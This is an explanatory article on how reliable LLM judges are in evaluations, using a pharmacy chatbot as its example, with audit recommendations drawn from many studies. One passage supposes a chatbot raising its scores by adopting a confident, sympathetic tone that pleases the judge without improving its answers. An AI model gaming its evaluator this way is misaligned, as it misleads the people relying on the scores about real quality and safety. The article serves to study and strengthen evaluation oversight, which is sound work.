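Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

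The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes hardly helped.

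The comparison slightly favors the best judge, because choosing it required the correct answers. The nine judges averaged about 67.5%, so a team with no labeled examples would still have gained about 4.5 percentage points by using the panel instead of picking a judge at random. But on two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. A team that can label some examples may do better by finding its best judge than by paying for all nine.

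In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that errors were more correlated among stronger judges than among weaker ones. Their main panel used five small open models, each with two prompts. The errors of these ten judges had a correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right far more often, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

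A panel can have a higher effective number of judges and still be less accurate. Hossain and colleagues also combined six strong judges with five weak ones, and this panel was worth 3.8 independent judges. Its judges made more varied mistakes, but they also made more of them, and the panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

Treating every vote as a separate piece of evidence can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 response pairs, each with ten votes. One test treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and another counted each pair once. In one category, the first test found a significant difference in 79% of the samples and the second in 52%. The same mistake can happen when one judge is run repeatedly. If the pharmacy scores 200 replies five times each,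 it has 1,000 scores but still only 200 replies to generalize from.

Repeated runs of the same model share even more of their errors than different models do. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) calculated that ten ratings by one model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings, depending on the model. For the most correlated model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised their worth only from 1.116 to 1.123 independent ratings. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels* (2026), adding copies of a judge already on the panel brought no improvement.

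These low numbers measure how much repetition helps a team find the correct answer. They are consistent with the earlier calculations about repeatability, because the random part of each score still averages out. Ten runs can make the pharmacy's verdicts much steadier, but the verdicts may still be wrong almost as often as with a single run.

Using several versions of the prompt is a compromise between one judge and a panel. Scale, a company that builds AI agents for businesses, reports that combining three judges with reworded prompts reduced the variance of its results by at least half. Averaging three independent runs of a single prompt should reduce the variance by two-thirds, so this result doesn't show that the rewording helped. But rewording can reveal that a verdict depends on the prompt's wording, which rerunning the same prompt can't. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt with the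 same meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

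## What a repeatable verdict does not show

If a judge passed every reply, its verdicts would never change between reruns, and the pharmacy would see a 100% pass rate even if its chatbot gave dangerous advice. The judge would be right only when the reply was good. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this judge as their extreme case in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

Real judges can come close to this. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions. If a judge like that reports almost no failures, the true failure rate could still be high, and people would have to check some of the conversations to find out.

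A repeatable verdict can therefore be wrong every time. Even a correct fail doesn't show whether the reply was slightly incomplete or could have killed someone.

### Steady judges that depend on the order

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments at temperature 0. Each judge chose the better of two answers to the same question. The researchers reran most of the judges three to five times, and also swapped the order of the answers.

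Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, with an alpha between runs of 0.992 on MT-Bench and 0.979 on JudgeBench, a benchmark where one answer is objectively correct. But swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of the MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of the JudgeBench pairs. A team that always showed the answers in the same order would have seen almost no disagreement between runs and missed the effect of order. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 on MT-Bench and changed its verdict on 12.2% of swapped pairs.

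Norman and colleagues measure position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons won by the answer in one position. The bias was 0.192 for Qwen and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and they treat anything above 0.10 as severe. These figures are hard to reconcile with the swap results. Qwen changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the answers were swapped, which could produce a bias of at most 0.095 if it never called a tie. Ties, or differences between the two tests, probably explain some of the gap. The swap results are easier to interpret, and they are worrying even without the bias figures.

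More repeatable judges weren't generally more biased. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an alpha of 0.977 and changed its verdict on 3.5% of swapped MT-Bench pairs, while MiniMax M2.7, the least repeatable judge on that benchmark, changed its verdict on 18.1%. A judge's repeatability doesn't reveal much about how it reaches its verdicts.

The pharmacy's judge grades one reply at a time, so it can't favor a reply because of its position. But it could have other fixed biases that reruns don't expose, such as passing any reply that tells the customer to see a pharmacist.

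### An agreement gap that comes mostly from ties

Norman and colleagues also found that the judges' raw agreement with humans was much higher than their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. On MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. The paper attributes this gap to chance agreement.

Chance agreement can't explain most of the gap between 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.51. If two verdicts were equally common, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. With three equally common verdicts, as the paper assumes, kappa would be 0.77. Chance agreement would have to be 69% for kappa to fall to 0.51.

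The raw agreement figure and kappa almost certainly cover different items. Humans could call a tie on MT-Bench, and raw agreement excludes those ties, while kappa apparently includes them. Suppose humans call a tie on 24 of 100 pairs and prefer the first answer in half of the other 76 and the second in the rest. A judge that never calls a tie and agrees with them on 85% of those 76 matches the humans on about 65 of all 100 pairs. Chance agreement is 38%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.43, which is typical of the published values.

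The results on RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, support this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement there was 95.6% and its kappa was 0.90, close to the 0.91 expected from chance correction alone.

A kappa of 0.51 therefore mostly means that judges and humans disagree about which answers are equally good, not that luck explains much of the 85% agreement. Ties are the borderline cases, so an agreement figure that excludes them measures the judge only on the easier comparisons.

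### Averaging a score that is too low

A judge that is too strict can give more repeatable verdicts than a fair one. Suppose a good reply should average 7.1, just above the pharmacy's effective cutoff of 6.5. With the earlier noise of 0.6 points, two runs disagree on its verdict 27% of the time. If the judge marks every reply two points too low, the same reply averages 5.1. It then almost always fails when it should pass, and two runs disagree only 2% of the time.

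In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how strict real LLM judges are. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national high-school exam from 0 to 1,000, three times each, and most also scored 1,400 English essays. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses before collecting the data.

The judges ranked the Brazilian essays about equally well, and their correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. But correlation doesn't measure how strict a judge is, and the judges' average scores differed by up to 219 points. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than the humans did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower.

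Running a judge repeatedly doesn't correct its strictness either. Across the twelve judges, the noise between runs had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Averaging 100 runs would reduce that to about 4 points, but Sonnet 4.6's average would still be 189 points too low.

Much of the noise came from the study's own temperature setting. Sunkavalli ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7, then reran part of the test at 0. Random sampling had produced between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the judge. Lowering the temperature removed this noise and made the scores more repeatable, but it moved no judge's average score by more than 9 points and left the scores about as wrong as before.

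In a later part of the study, which wasn't planned in advance, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays at a cutoff of 600, judging by their human scores. Measuring the judge's average error on 100 human-scored essays and adding it back to the judge's scores reduced wrong fails to 10% but raised wrong passes from 1% to 16%. More than a quarter of the verdicts were still wrong because the judge and the humans disagreed about individual essays, which adding the same amount to every score can't fix.

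The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from correction websites and may be poor. The English essays had two trained raters, so Sunkavalli could use one rater as the standard and compare the judges with the other. On one set of these essays, the second rater wrongly failed 4%, and the judges wrongly failed between 11% and 86%. But the judges had to give only a score, so these results may not apply to judges that reason first.

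Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a similar problem with two small judge models that can run on a personal computer. Each model scored 300 answers three times on a scale from 0 to 100, and nine people scored the same answers.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
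| Average difference from the human score | 23 points too high | 9.5 points too high |

Llama repeated its scores more often but was further from the humans on both measures. On mathematics questions, its scores barely correlated with the humans' (0.03). The answers came from GPT-2, a tiny and very old model, so many were probably bad. That would leave little variation in quality to detect, which could partly explain the low correlations, but it wouldn't explain why scores were 23 points too high on average. Both judges are also far weaker than the ones most companies would use today.

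### How badly a reply fails

Suppose the pharmacy's judge were perfectly accurate. The pharmacy tests two chatbots whose underlying scores follow bell curves, and it considers any reply that scores below 4.5 dangerous.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 2 |
| Replies that pass (6.5 or higher) | 69% | 69% |
| Dangerous replies (below 4.5) | 0.6% | 6.7% |

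Chatbot B gives about eleven times as many dangerous replies, but the pass rates are identical. The average score would mislead the pharmacy too, since B's is higher.

B's scores are A's scores stretched to twice their distance from the cutoff. A 5 becomes a 3.5 and an 8 becomes a 9.5. For a cutoff $c$ and a stretch $D$, each score $x$ becomes

$$x' = c + D(x - c)$$

No score crosses the cutoff, so every verdict stays the same. Cole studies this kind of change, and it works for any set of scores, whether or not they follow a bell curve.

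A second cutoff exposes the stretch in this example. If the pharmacy reports "pass", "fail" and "dangerous", it can see that B has more replies in the last group. For bell curves, two cutoffs are always enough, because the shares above them determine both the average and the standard deviation. If the cutoffs $c_1$ and $c_2$ lie $z_1$ and $z_2$ standard deviations below the average, then

$$s = \frac{c_1 - c_2}{z_2 - z_1}$$

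For chatbot B, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so $s$ is (6.5 − 4.5) / (1.5 − 0.5), or 2. With only one cutoff, the pharmacy would know that the average was half a standard deviation above it, but not the size of a standard deviation. If the scores don't follow a bell curve, adding a third grade may not reveal the stretch. For example, if all the failing replies scored 6, the stretch would move them to 5.5, which is still above the second cutoff.

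Cole's stretching experiment measured how visible the change becomes with a third grade, using answers to math problems from MATH and science problems from SciBench. Each stretch moved between 2% and 11% of the probability to different combinations of grades on the seven criteria. With samples of 1,024 answers, a statistical test could detect the change at least 96.5% of the time.

The test had an unrealistic advantage because it used the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which a real monitoring system would have to estimate. Cole also created the stretches himself, so the experiment confirms the mathematics on realistic data but doesn't show how often such changes happen.

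Even with more grades, scores can change within a grade. If every dangerous reply went from a 4 to a 1, three grades wouldn't show it. A finer scale would, but even exact scores can't show whether a chatbot has improved or has only learned to please the judge in a way that looks the same. A confident, sympathetic tone might raise the scores for accuracy, clarity and completeness together, as better answers would. Cole constructed two cases with identical grades whose implied accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. His searches found no such case arising naturally, but catching one would require checking the answers against outside evidence.

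That check relies on a model of real improvement in which a single underlying ability raises the scores on all the criteria. The model roughly fitted the math and science results, but on HealthBench its predictions were worse than assuming that nothing had changed. Cole suggests that medical tasks may be too varied to improve together. The stretching argument still holds because it doesn't need this model. But the pharmacy's questions are medical, so it shouldn't assume that the model would help it tell real progress from a more persuasive tone.

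### Why two grades can rank better than three

*Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It shows that an imperfect judge using two grades can rank several chatbots correctly without human labels, under fairly mild assumptions, but that with three or more grades the true ranking can be impossible to determine even from unlimited data.

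Suppose a judge wrongly passes a share $a$ of bad replies and wrongly fails a share $b$ of good ones. If a chatbot's true pass rate is $\theta$, its observed pass rate is

$$p = (1-b)\,\theta + a\,(1-\theta) = a + (1-a-b)\,\theta$$

As long as $a$ and $b$ add up to less than 1, a higher true pass rate gives a higher observed one. If both error rates are the same for every chatbot, the pharmacy can rank its chatbots without knowing either rate, but it can't tell what the true pass rates are.

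With three grades, there are more ways for the judge to be wrong, and they can favor different chatbots. Here is a made-up case with 1 point for a complete reply, half a point for a partly correct one and nothing for a wrong one:

| | Chatbot C | Chatbot D |
|---|---|---|
| Judge gives 1 point | 50% | 30% |
| Judge gives half a point | 10% | 40% |
| Judge gives nothing | 40% | 30% |
| True average if the judge is always right | 0.55 | 0.50 |
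| True average if the judge gives nothing to a third of partly correct replies | 0.575 | 0.60 |

In the last row, the judge gives half a point to only two-thirds of D's partly correct replies. Those half-point replies are 40% of D's total, so 60% of its replies are actually partly correct, which is enough to put D ahead. The judge's grades are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would never show which chatbot is better.

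This doesn't contradict Cole, because the two papers have different goals. Vossler and colleagues want to rank chatbots by their true quality, which with two grades means only the share of acceptable replies. By that standard, chatbots A and B are tied. Cole wants to detect changes in the judge's scores, including changes among replies that fail, and doesn't assume the scores are correct.

A team can also collect three grades and merge two of them whenever it wants a pass rate, so it doesn't have to choose. Ranking with three grades can still work in practice, because the chatbots that the theorem shows can't be ranked are usually close together. On MT-Bench, where answers get more than two grades, Vossler and colleagues reproduced the human ranking of the models exactly after excluding scores that models gave themselves.

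The assumption of equal error rates is more doubtful. A judge is presumably more likely to pass a near miss than a dangerous reply. Two chatbots could each give 20% bad replies, with one giving only near misses and the other only dangerous replies. If the judge wrongly passes 30% of near misses and 5% of dangerous replies, the first chatbot's measured pass rate will be 5 points higher, even though their true pass rates are the same. The differences among failing replies that a verdict hides can therefore also distort the pass rate.

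Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case where a judge's unequal error rates reversed a ranking. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, but in Mistral Large's scoring, Gemma came out 12.7 points behind. Mistral Large was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for Gemma than for Qwen, and it was especially bad at detecting Gemma's errors.

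### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

If the pharmacy knows its judge's error rates, it can work backward from the observed pass rate to the true one. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

$$\theta = \frac{p - a}{1 - a - b}$$

Suppose pharmacists label some other replies and find that the judge wrongly passes 40% of the bad ones and wrongly fails 2% of the good ones. The chatbot's observed pass rate is 90%, so its true pass rate is about (0.90 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.02), or 86%. The chatbot had just met the release rule, but by this estimate it shouldn't ship, even if the judge returned the same 90% in every run.

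The correction can also go the other way. Lee and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly passes 30% of bad answers and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. This judge overestimates any true pass rate below 75% and underestimates any above it. For the judge that passes everything, $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. No correction can work for that judge, because its verdicts are the same whatever the true pass rate is.

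A corrected pass rate is also more uncertain. If the pharmacists labeled $m_0$ bad replies and $m_1$ good ones, and the judge graded $n$ replies, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_1}}{(1-a-b)^2}$$

With 100 labels of each kind and 200 graded replies, the 95% interval for the true pass rate runs from about 78% to 95%, so the pharmacy can't be sure that the chatbot misses the 90% mark. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), a corrected difference between two experimental conditions had an interval from −15 to +20 percentage points, so even the direction of the difference is unclear.

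The pharmacy would have done better to have the pharmacists grade the 200 replies directly. With a true pass rate of 86%, the margin of error would be about 5 points instead of 9. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, a large collection of human votes between pairs of answers. For all seven judges they tried, using a given number of human labels directly was more precise than using them to correct the judge. On an easier benchmark, correcting the judge was more precise. Correction also makes more sense if the pharmacy can reuse its labels for later versions of the chatbot.

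Reusing a judge's measured error rates is safe only if those rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers were similar, and measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs. It then applied the correction to judgments on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that this assumes constant error rates. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the new replies are better or worse overall, as long as the judge's error rates on good replies and on bad replies each stay the same.

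In Fiedler's biology example, correcting for the judge's error rates did not fix the comparison between the two models. The judge wrongly put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying one set of error rates to both models widened that gap to 33 points. Measuring the error rates separately for each model made the interval too wide to be useful. Another method, which relies on human labels for each model and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise, put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when a judge is this poor, instead of looking for a better formula.

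All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human ratings from software engineering. In one, six people rated the notes that programmers attach to code changes on a scale from 0 to 4. For nearly half of the notes, their ratings were at least two points apart. A study that uses the median rating as the correct answer would count a judge as wrong for giving the same rating as two of the six people.

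The disagreement doesn't fully explain the judges' errors, since they still did worse overall than a typical human rater did when compared with the rest of the group. But if pharmacists disagree about whether the ibuprofen reply should pass, the judge's error rate on replies like it depends on which pharmacists labeled them. The corrected pass rate then estimates the share of replies those particular pharmacists would have passed.

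## What auditors should ask for

An auditor who sees only one run's verdicts can't tell whether another run would give the same result. Suppose the pharmacy's new release rule has the chatbot answer 400 questions, allows at most 5% of its replies to fail, and requires an outside auditor to approve the result before launch.

### A release decision that changes with the run

The pharmacy runs its judge five times on the same 400 replies without changing anything, and 18, 23, 21, 17 and 24 replies fail. The limit is 20 failures, so the chatbot could ship after only two of the five runs. The average is 20.6 failures, or 5.15%.

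If the auditor asks for only one run, the pharmacy can choose which one to send. If each run of the judge has a 40% chance of meeting the limit, the pharmacy has a 78% chance of getting at least one passing result in three tries. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulated a similar problem, in which a developer tries ten versions of an evaluation and reports only the best result. This inflated the reported score by an average of 0.26 points on a five-point scale.

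The auditor should therefore ask for every run, including discarded ones, and for the results of each reply. They might look like this:

| Runs in which the reply failed | Number of replies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 355 |
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 |

If the pharmacy takes a majority vote on each reply, only the 16 replies that failed in at least three of the five runs count as failures. The failure rate is then 4%, and the chatbot ships. If the pharmacy instead averages the failure rates of the five runs, the result exceeds the limit. Either rule is defensible, but a team that chooses between them after seeing the results can decide whether the chatbot passes.

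### The evidence to request

| Ask for | Reason |
|---|---|
| Raw scores from every run | Verdicts alone can't show how noisy the judge is or how badly a reply failed |
| The judge's model version, host, prompt and settings | Nobody can repeat a run without them, and an unset temperature may mean the provider's default |
| The cutoff, with proof of when the team fixed it | A team that has already seen the scores can choose a flattering cutoff |
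| Reruns with nothing changed | A single run contains no information about rerun disagreement |
| Rerun disagreement, overall and near the cutoff | A large number of easy replies can hide unstable verdicts on the close ones |
| Raw agreement, and either alpha or the share of fails that repeat | Raw agreement is high whenever nearly everything passes |
| Results at neighboring cutoffs | They show how much the decision depends on the exact cutoff |
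| A set of replies graded by people | Reruns can't reveal errors that the judge makes every time |
| Parsing failures and the fallback rule | Software may turn an answer it can't read into a verdict |

Pairs of the pharmacy's five runs disagree on an average of 18.8 of the 400 verdicts, or 4.7%. Raw agreement is 95.3%, but alpha is only 0.52, and a reply that fails in one run has a 54% chance of failing in another. Suppose a sixth run gives 60 of the replies a 6 or a 7, the scores on either side of the cutoff, and every reply whose verdict changed across the first five runs is among those 60. Pairs of the first five runs would then disagree on an average of 31% of the replies near the cutoff.

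The results for each reply also help the auditor check whether something changed between runs. If the noise is independent from reply to reply, a disagreement of 4.7% implies that the number of failures should have a standard deviation of about 3.1. The five totals have a standard deviation of 3.05, so nothing looks wrong. If they had varied several times as much, the auditor would have reason to suspect that something had shifted many scores at once, such as an update to the judge. Scale found that metrics from the same test could change by up to 10–15% between days, which is a good reason to spread the reruns over several days.

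Parsing errors matter most when few replies fail. Suppose the software can't read the judge's output for 8 of the 400 replies and records a pass for each. Those 8 replies equal 40% of the number allowed to fail. They could be some of the worst replies, because a judge might refuse to grade dangerous advice.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) describes an experiment in which two judges debated for up to three rounds which of two answers was better. When a small model debated a much stronger one, accuracy was up to 32 percentage points higher at the end than after the first round. But if the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. Enough of these arbitrary votes would lower first-round accuracy and make the debate look more useful than it was. The team hadn't kept the raw responses, so it couldn't tell how often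 this had happened. The paper recommends that every evaluation report the number of readable verdicts and the fallback rule for unreadable ones.

The auditor should also ask for new reruns and human checks whenever the judge changes, even if the new judge is supposed to be better. Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of two model families on three sets of paired answers. Only two of the 18 upgrades clearly improved accuracy, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No judge was best on every dataset. If the pharmacy upgrades its judge and the failure rate falls from 5.15% to 4%, it should run both judges on the same replies before concluding that the chatbot improved.

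Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges overlaps with much of this list. As Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, Google recommends scoring the same output several times, comparing the judge with human experts using chance-corrected statistics, and running at least two models. Google treats large swings in the score as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. That is often a good guess, but a reply can also be borderline under a clear rubric, so the auditor should read the judge's reasoning before asking for a new rubric.

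### Which replies people should check

Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, another Google guide, suggests testing a new judge on 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. This is a reasonable first check, but a random sample of that size is far too small for the pharmacy's audit. At a failure rate of 5%, 50 replies would include only two or three bad ones, too few to estimate how often the judge misses them.

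It makes sense to start with the 45 replies that failed at least once, because replies with mixed verdicts are a good place to look for errors. In one of Messing's tests, judges compared how favorably 50 responses portrayed different countries. The more a response's verdicts varied across judges, prompts and temperatures, the less often they tended to match the majority view of nine people (a correlation of −0.68 between variation and accuracy).

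But the pharmacists also need to check replies that passed every time. If eight of those 355 replies were bad, a random sample of 100 would miss all eight about 7% of the time, and eight extra failures would put the chatbot well over the limit. A pharmacist who needs three minutes per reply could grade all 400 in 20 hours. For a set this small, that may be a better use of time than trying to prove that the judge is accurate.

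### Judge noise and the small number of replies

The pharmacy's 5.15% is uncertain for two separate reasons. The judge might have given different verdicts, and the 400 questions might have been different questions. For $N$ replies and $k$ runs, the standard error of the average failure rate is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nk}}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the replies' underlying failure rates, and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance of repeated verdicts on the same reply, which is half the rerun disagreement. In this example, $\sigma_b^2$ is about 0.025 and $\sigma_w^2$ is about 0.024. The table shows the standard errors in percentage points.

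| Source of uncertainty | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge noise | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0 |
| Having only 400 replies | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both together | 1.11 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

With five runs, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 3.4% to 6.9%. Unlimited runs would only narrow it to 3.6% to 6.7%, so the pharmacy needs more replies to settle the question, rather than more runs of its judge on these replies.

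The auditor presumably wants to know how the chatbot will do with real customers, not just how good these 400 answers are, so the second source of uncertainty matters. Even the wider interval assumes that the 400 questions are a random sample of what customers ask, which is unlikely if the pharmacy's own staff made them up.

Larger audits can separate these sources with ready-made statistical models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) demonstrated one such method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks in its report AI 800-3, and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. The UK AI Security Institute has released open-source statistical models that jointly estimate the performance of the system under test and the quality of its automated grader.

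The pharmacy's interval also leaves out the uncertainty from its choice of judge. Messing had three judges decide whether 141 responses to hazardous prompts were safe, using five wordings of the judging prompt, three temperatures and eight repeats of each combination. The largest share of the variance, 44%, came from judges disagreeing about which particular responses were safe. Prompt wording and temperature each contributed less than 5%. A different statistical model put the judges' share at 87%, so the exact figure doesn't mean much, but judge disagreement was well above the other sources in both models.

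Ignoring these differences makes intervals too narrow. In the safety test, ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value only 80% of the time, compared with 93% for intervals that accounted for the whole setup. When the judges rated political ideology, ordinary intervals contained the right value only 49% of the time. Five reruns of the pharmacy's judge can't reveal this problem, so the auditor should ask for at least one run with a different judge.

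Separate results for each category would help too. Of the hazard categories in Messing's test, specialized advice had the least leftover noise, and sex crimes had more than 30 times as much. Yet Vishnubhotla and colleagues found judges unreliable on financial advice and more reliable on violence. These findings are compatible because two judges can each give the same verdict on a piece of advice every time and still disagree with each other.

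### A third verdict

Laboratories have the same problem when they test whether a factory's wastewater contains too much mercury. If a reading is just below the legal limit, the true value may be above it. Eurachem, a network of European chemistry laboratories, considers a result clear only if its whole uncertainty interval lies on one side of the limit. Any other result needs a decision rule based on the risks of being wrong.

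The simplest rule compares the reading with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. Under this rule, a sample whose true value is exactly at the limit passes about half the time. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), from UKAS, the body that accredits British laboratories, has an appendix on the problem with rules like this.

The usual solution is a guard band, a safety margin between the official limit and the limit for passing. ISOBudgets' *Guard Banding* explains that laboratories typically choose its width to keep the chance of a wrong pass below 2% or 5%. For a 5% chance and noise that follows a bell curve, the guard band is 1.645 standard errors. With five runs, the pharmacy's is 1.645 × 0.87, or 1.43 percentage points. A margin on each side of the limit gives three outcomes:

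| Average failure rate over five runs | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 3.57% or less (up to 14 failures) | Pass |
| Between 3.57% and 6.43% | Indeterminate |
| 6.43% or more (at least 26 failures) | Fail |

The chatbot's 5.15% is indeterminate. ILAC G8, a guideline from the international association of laboratory accreditation bodies, offers a similar scheme with "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" between pass and fail.

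The width of the guard band depends on who should bear the risk. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) distinguishes the consumer's risk, that a bad item passes, from the producer's risk, that a good one fails. A margin below the 5% limit protects the pharmacy's customers, and one above it protects the pharmacy.

Results can still change with an indeterminate category because it adds a second boundary. A chatbot that averages 3.57% could pass one audit and be indeterminate in the next. But a complete reversal becomes very unlikely. If the pharmacy judged the same replies five more times, the new average would have to differ by 2.86 points to turn a pass into a fail, which is about six times the standard deviation of the difference. Yorke's comparisons showed the same pattern, with many changes into and out of ties but few reversals.

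Guard bands protect only against random error. The international guide on the subject, JCGM 106 (OIML, *Evaluation of measurement data*, 2012), assumes that the user has already corrected for every significant systematic error. If the pharmacy's judge misses most of the dangerous replies, the chatbot could easily clear the guard band and still be unsafe, so the human checks have to come first.

### What exam designers report

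Educational testing has rules for this too. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* in 2014. For exams that sort people into categories such as pass and fail, the *Standards* calls for an estimate of how many test takers would get the same result on two replications of the test, the standard error near each cut score, and a clear account of how the test's designers chose that score.

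Most of this carries over to LLM judges and is easier to do, because the pharmacy can just run its judge again. However, rerunning the judge is more like re-marking the same exam paper than giving the candidate a new exam, so it doesn't measure the variation that would come from new questions.

Exam designers' usual benchmarks may also be too lenient for safety evaluations. The pharmacy's 95.3% agreement is well above the old 85% rule of thumb for serious decisions, even though nearly half of its failures don't repeat. Such high agreement is harder to reach on a licensing exam that fails a third of its candidates. When failures are rare, the auditor should set a separate target for how many of them repeat.

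### What official texts require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a formal requirement. According to the European Commission, the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that these companies can also show in other ways that they comply with the law. The Commission was due to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026.

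Companies that follow the safety chapter have to show that their model evaluations are reproducible, which the code defines as giving consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. One way is to have an independent group reproduce the results. The code also suggests rerunning evaluations several times under different conditions. But its rules for evaluations don't mention LLM judges or specify how much two runs may differ. The pharmacy's runs with 18 and 23 failures are statistically consistent, yet they lead to opposite decisions.

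*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more specific advice for outside evaluators. It was written by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU. It recommends that evaluators validate a judge against human judgments on a representative sample, keep logs of the judge's work, and record the model version, provider, prompts and settings. It also warns that outputs can vary even at temperature 0, and that majority votes and averages measure different things.

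An evaluator could follow all of this advice and still not know how often the judge's verdicts change. The document recommends several trials per question, but each trial normally uses a new response from the tested model, which mixes the model's variation with the judge's. It tells evaluators to take extra care with graders that don't always give the same result, but doesn't ask them to rerun the judge on fixed responses or to report what happens near a cutoff. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which is what Bloom and many other safety evaluations measure.

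The network built partly on AI 800-2, a NIST draft. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for public comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. The practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations are only beginning to emerge.

### Cost, delay and the need for an answer

Rerunning a judge is usually cheap. Messing's safety test used 50,760 calls and cost about $12. At that rate, the pharmacy's four extra runs would cost about 40 cents. A judge that reasons at length about long conversations could cost a hundred times as much, which would still be only about $40.

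Auditors also have little reason to ask for dozens of runs. Messing estimates that running each combination of three judges and three prompts once would cut the standard error of the safety test by 49%, for nine times the cost of a single run. Using three judges, five prompts and eight repeats of each combination would cost 120 times as much as a single run but cut the standard error by only another 3%. Auditors should be most reluctant to give up human grading, even though it is the expensive part of an audit.

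Delay is a more serious concern. Spreading five runs over a week holds up a release by a week, and an indeterminate result can hold it up much longer. If the chatbot's true failure rate were 4%, well within the rule, it would have only about a 29% chance of clearing the guard band with 400 replies, but more than a 75% chance with 1,600. A company that expects a close result should collect more replies before the audit instead of arguing about the guard band afterward.

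The rule should also state in advance whether the chatbot can launch after an "indeterminate" verdict. For medical advice, it should probably stay off the market until there is more evidence, which amounts to lowering the limit from 5% to 3.57%. If the judge were only checking whether replies sound friendly, the pharmacy could reasonably launch and keep monitoring. Even when an indeterminate verdict leads to the same action as a fail, the category is useful because the pharmacy would know to collect more evidence before rebuilding its chatbot.

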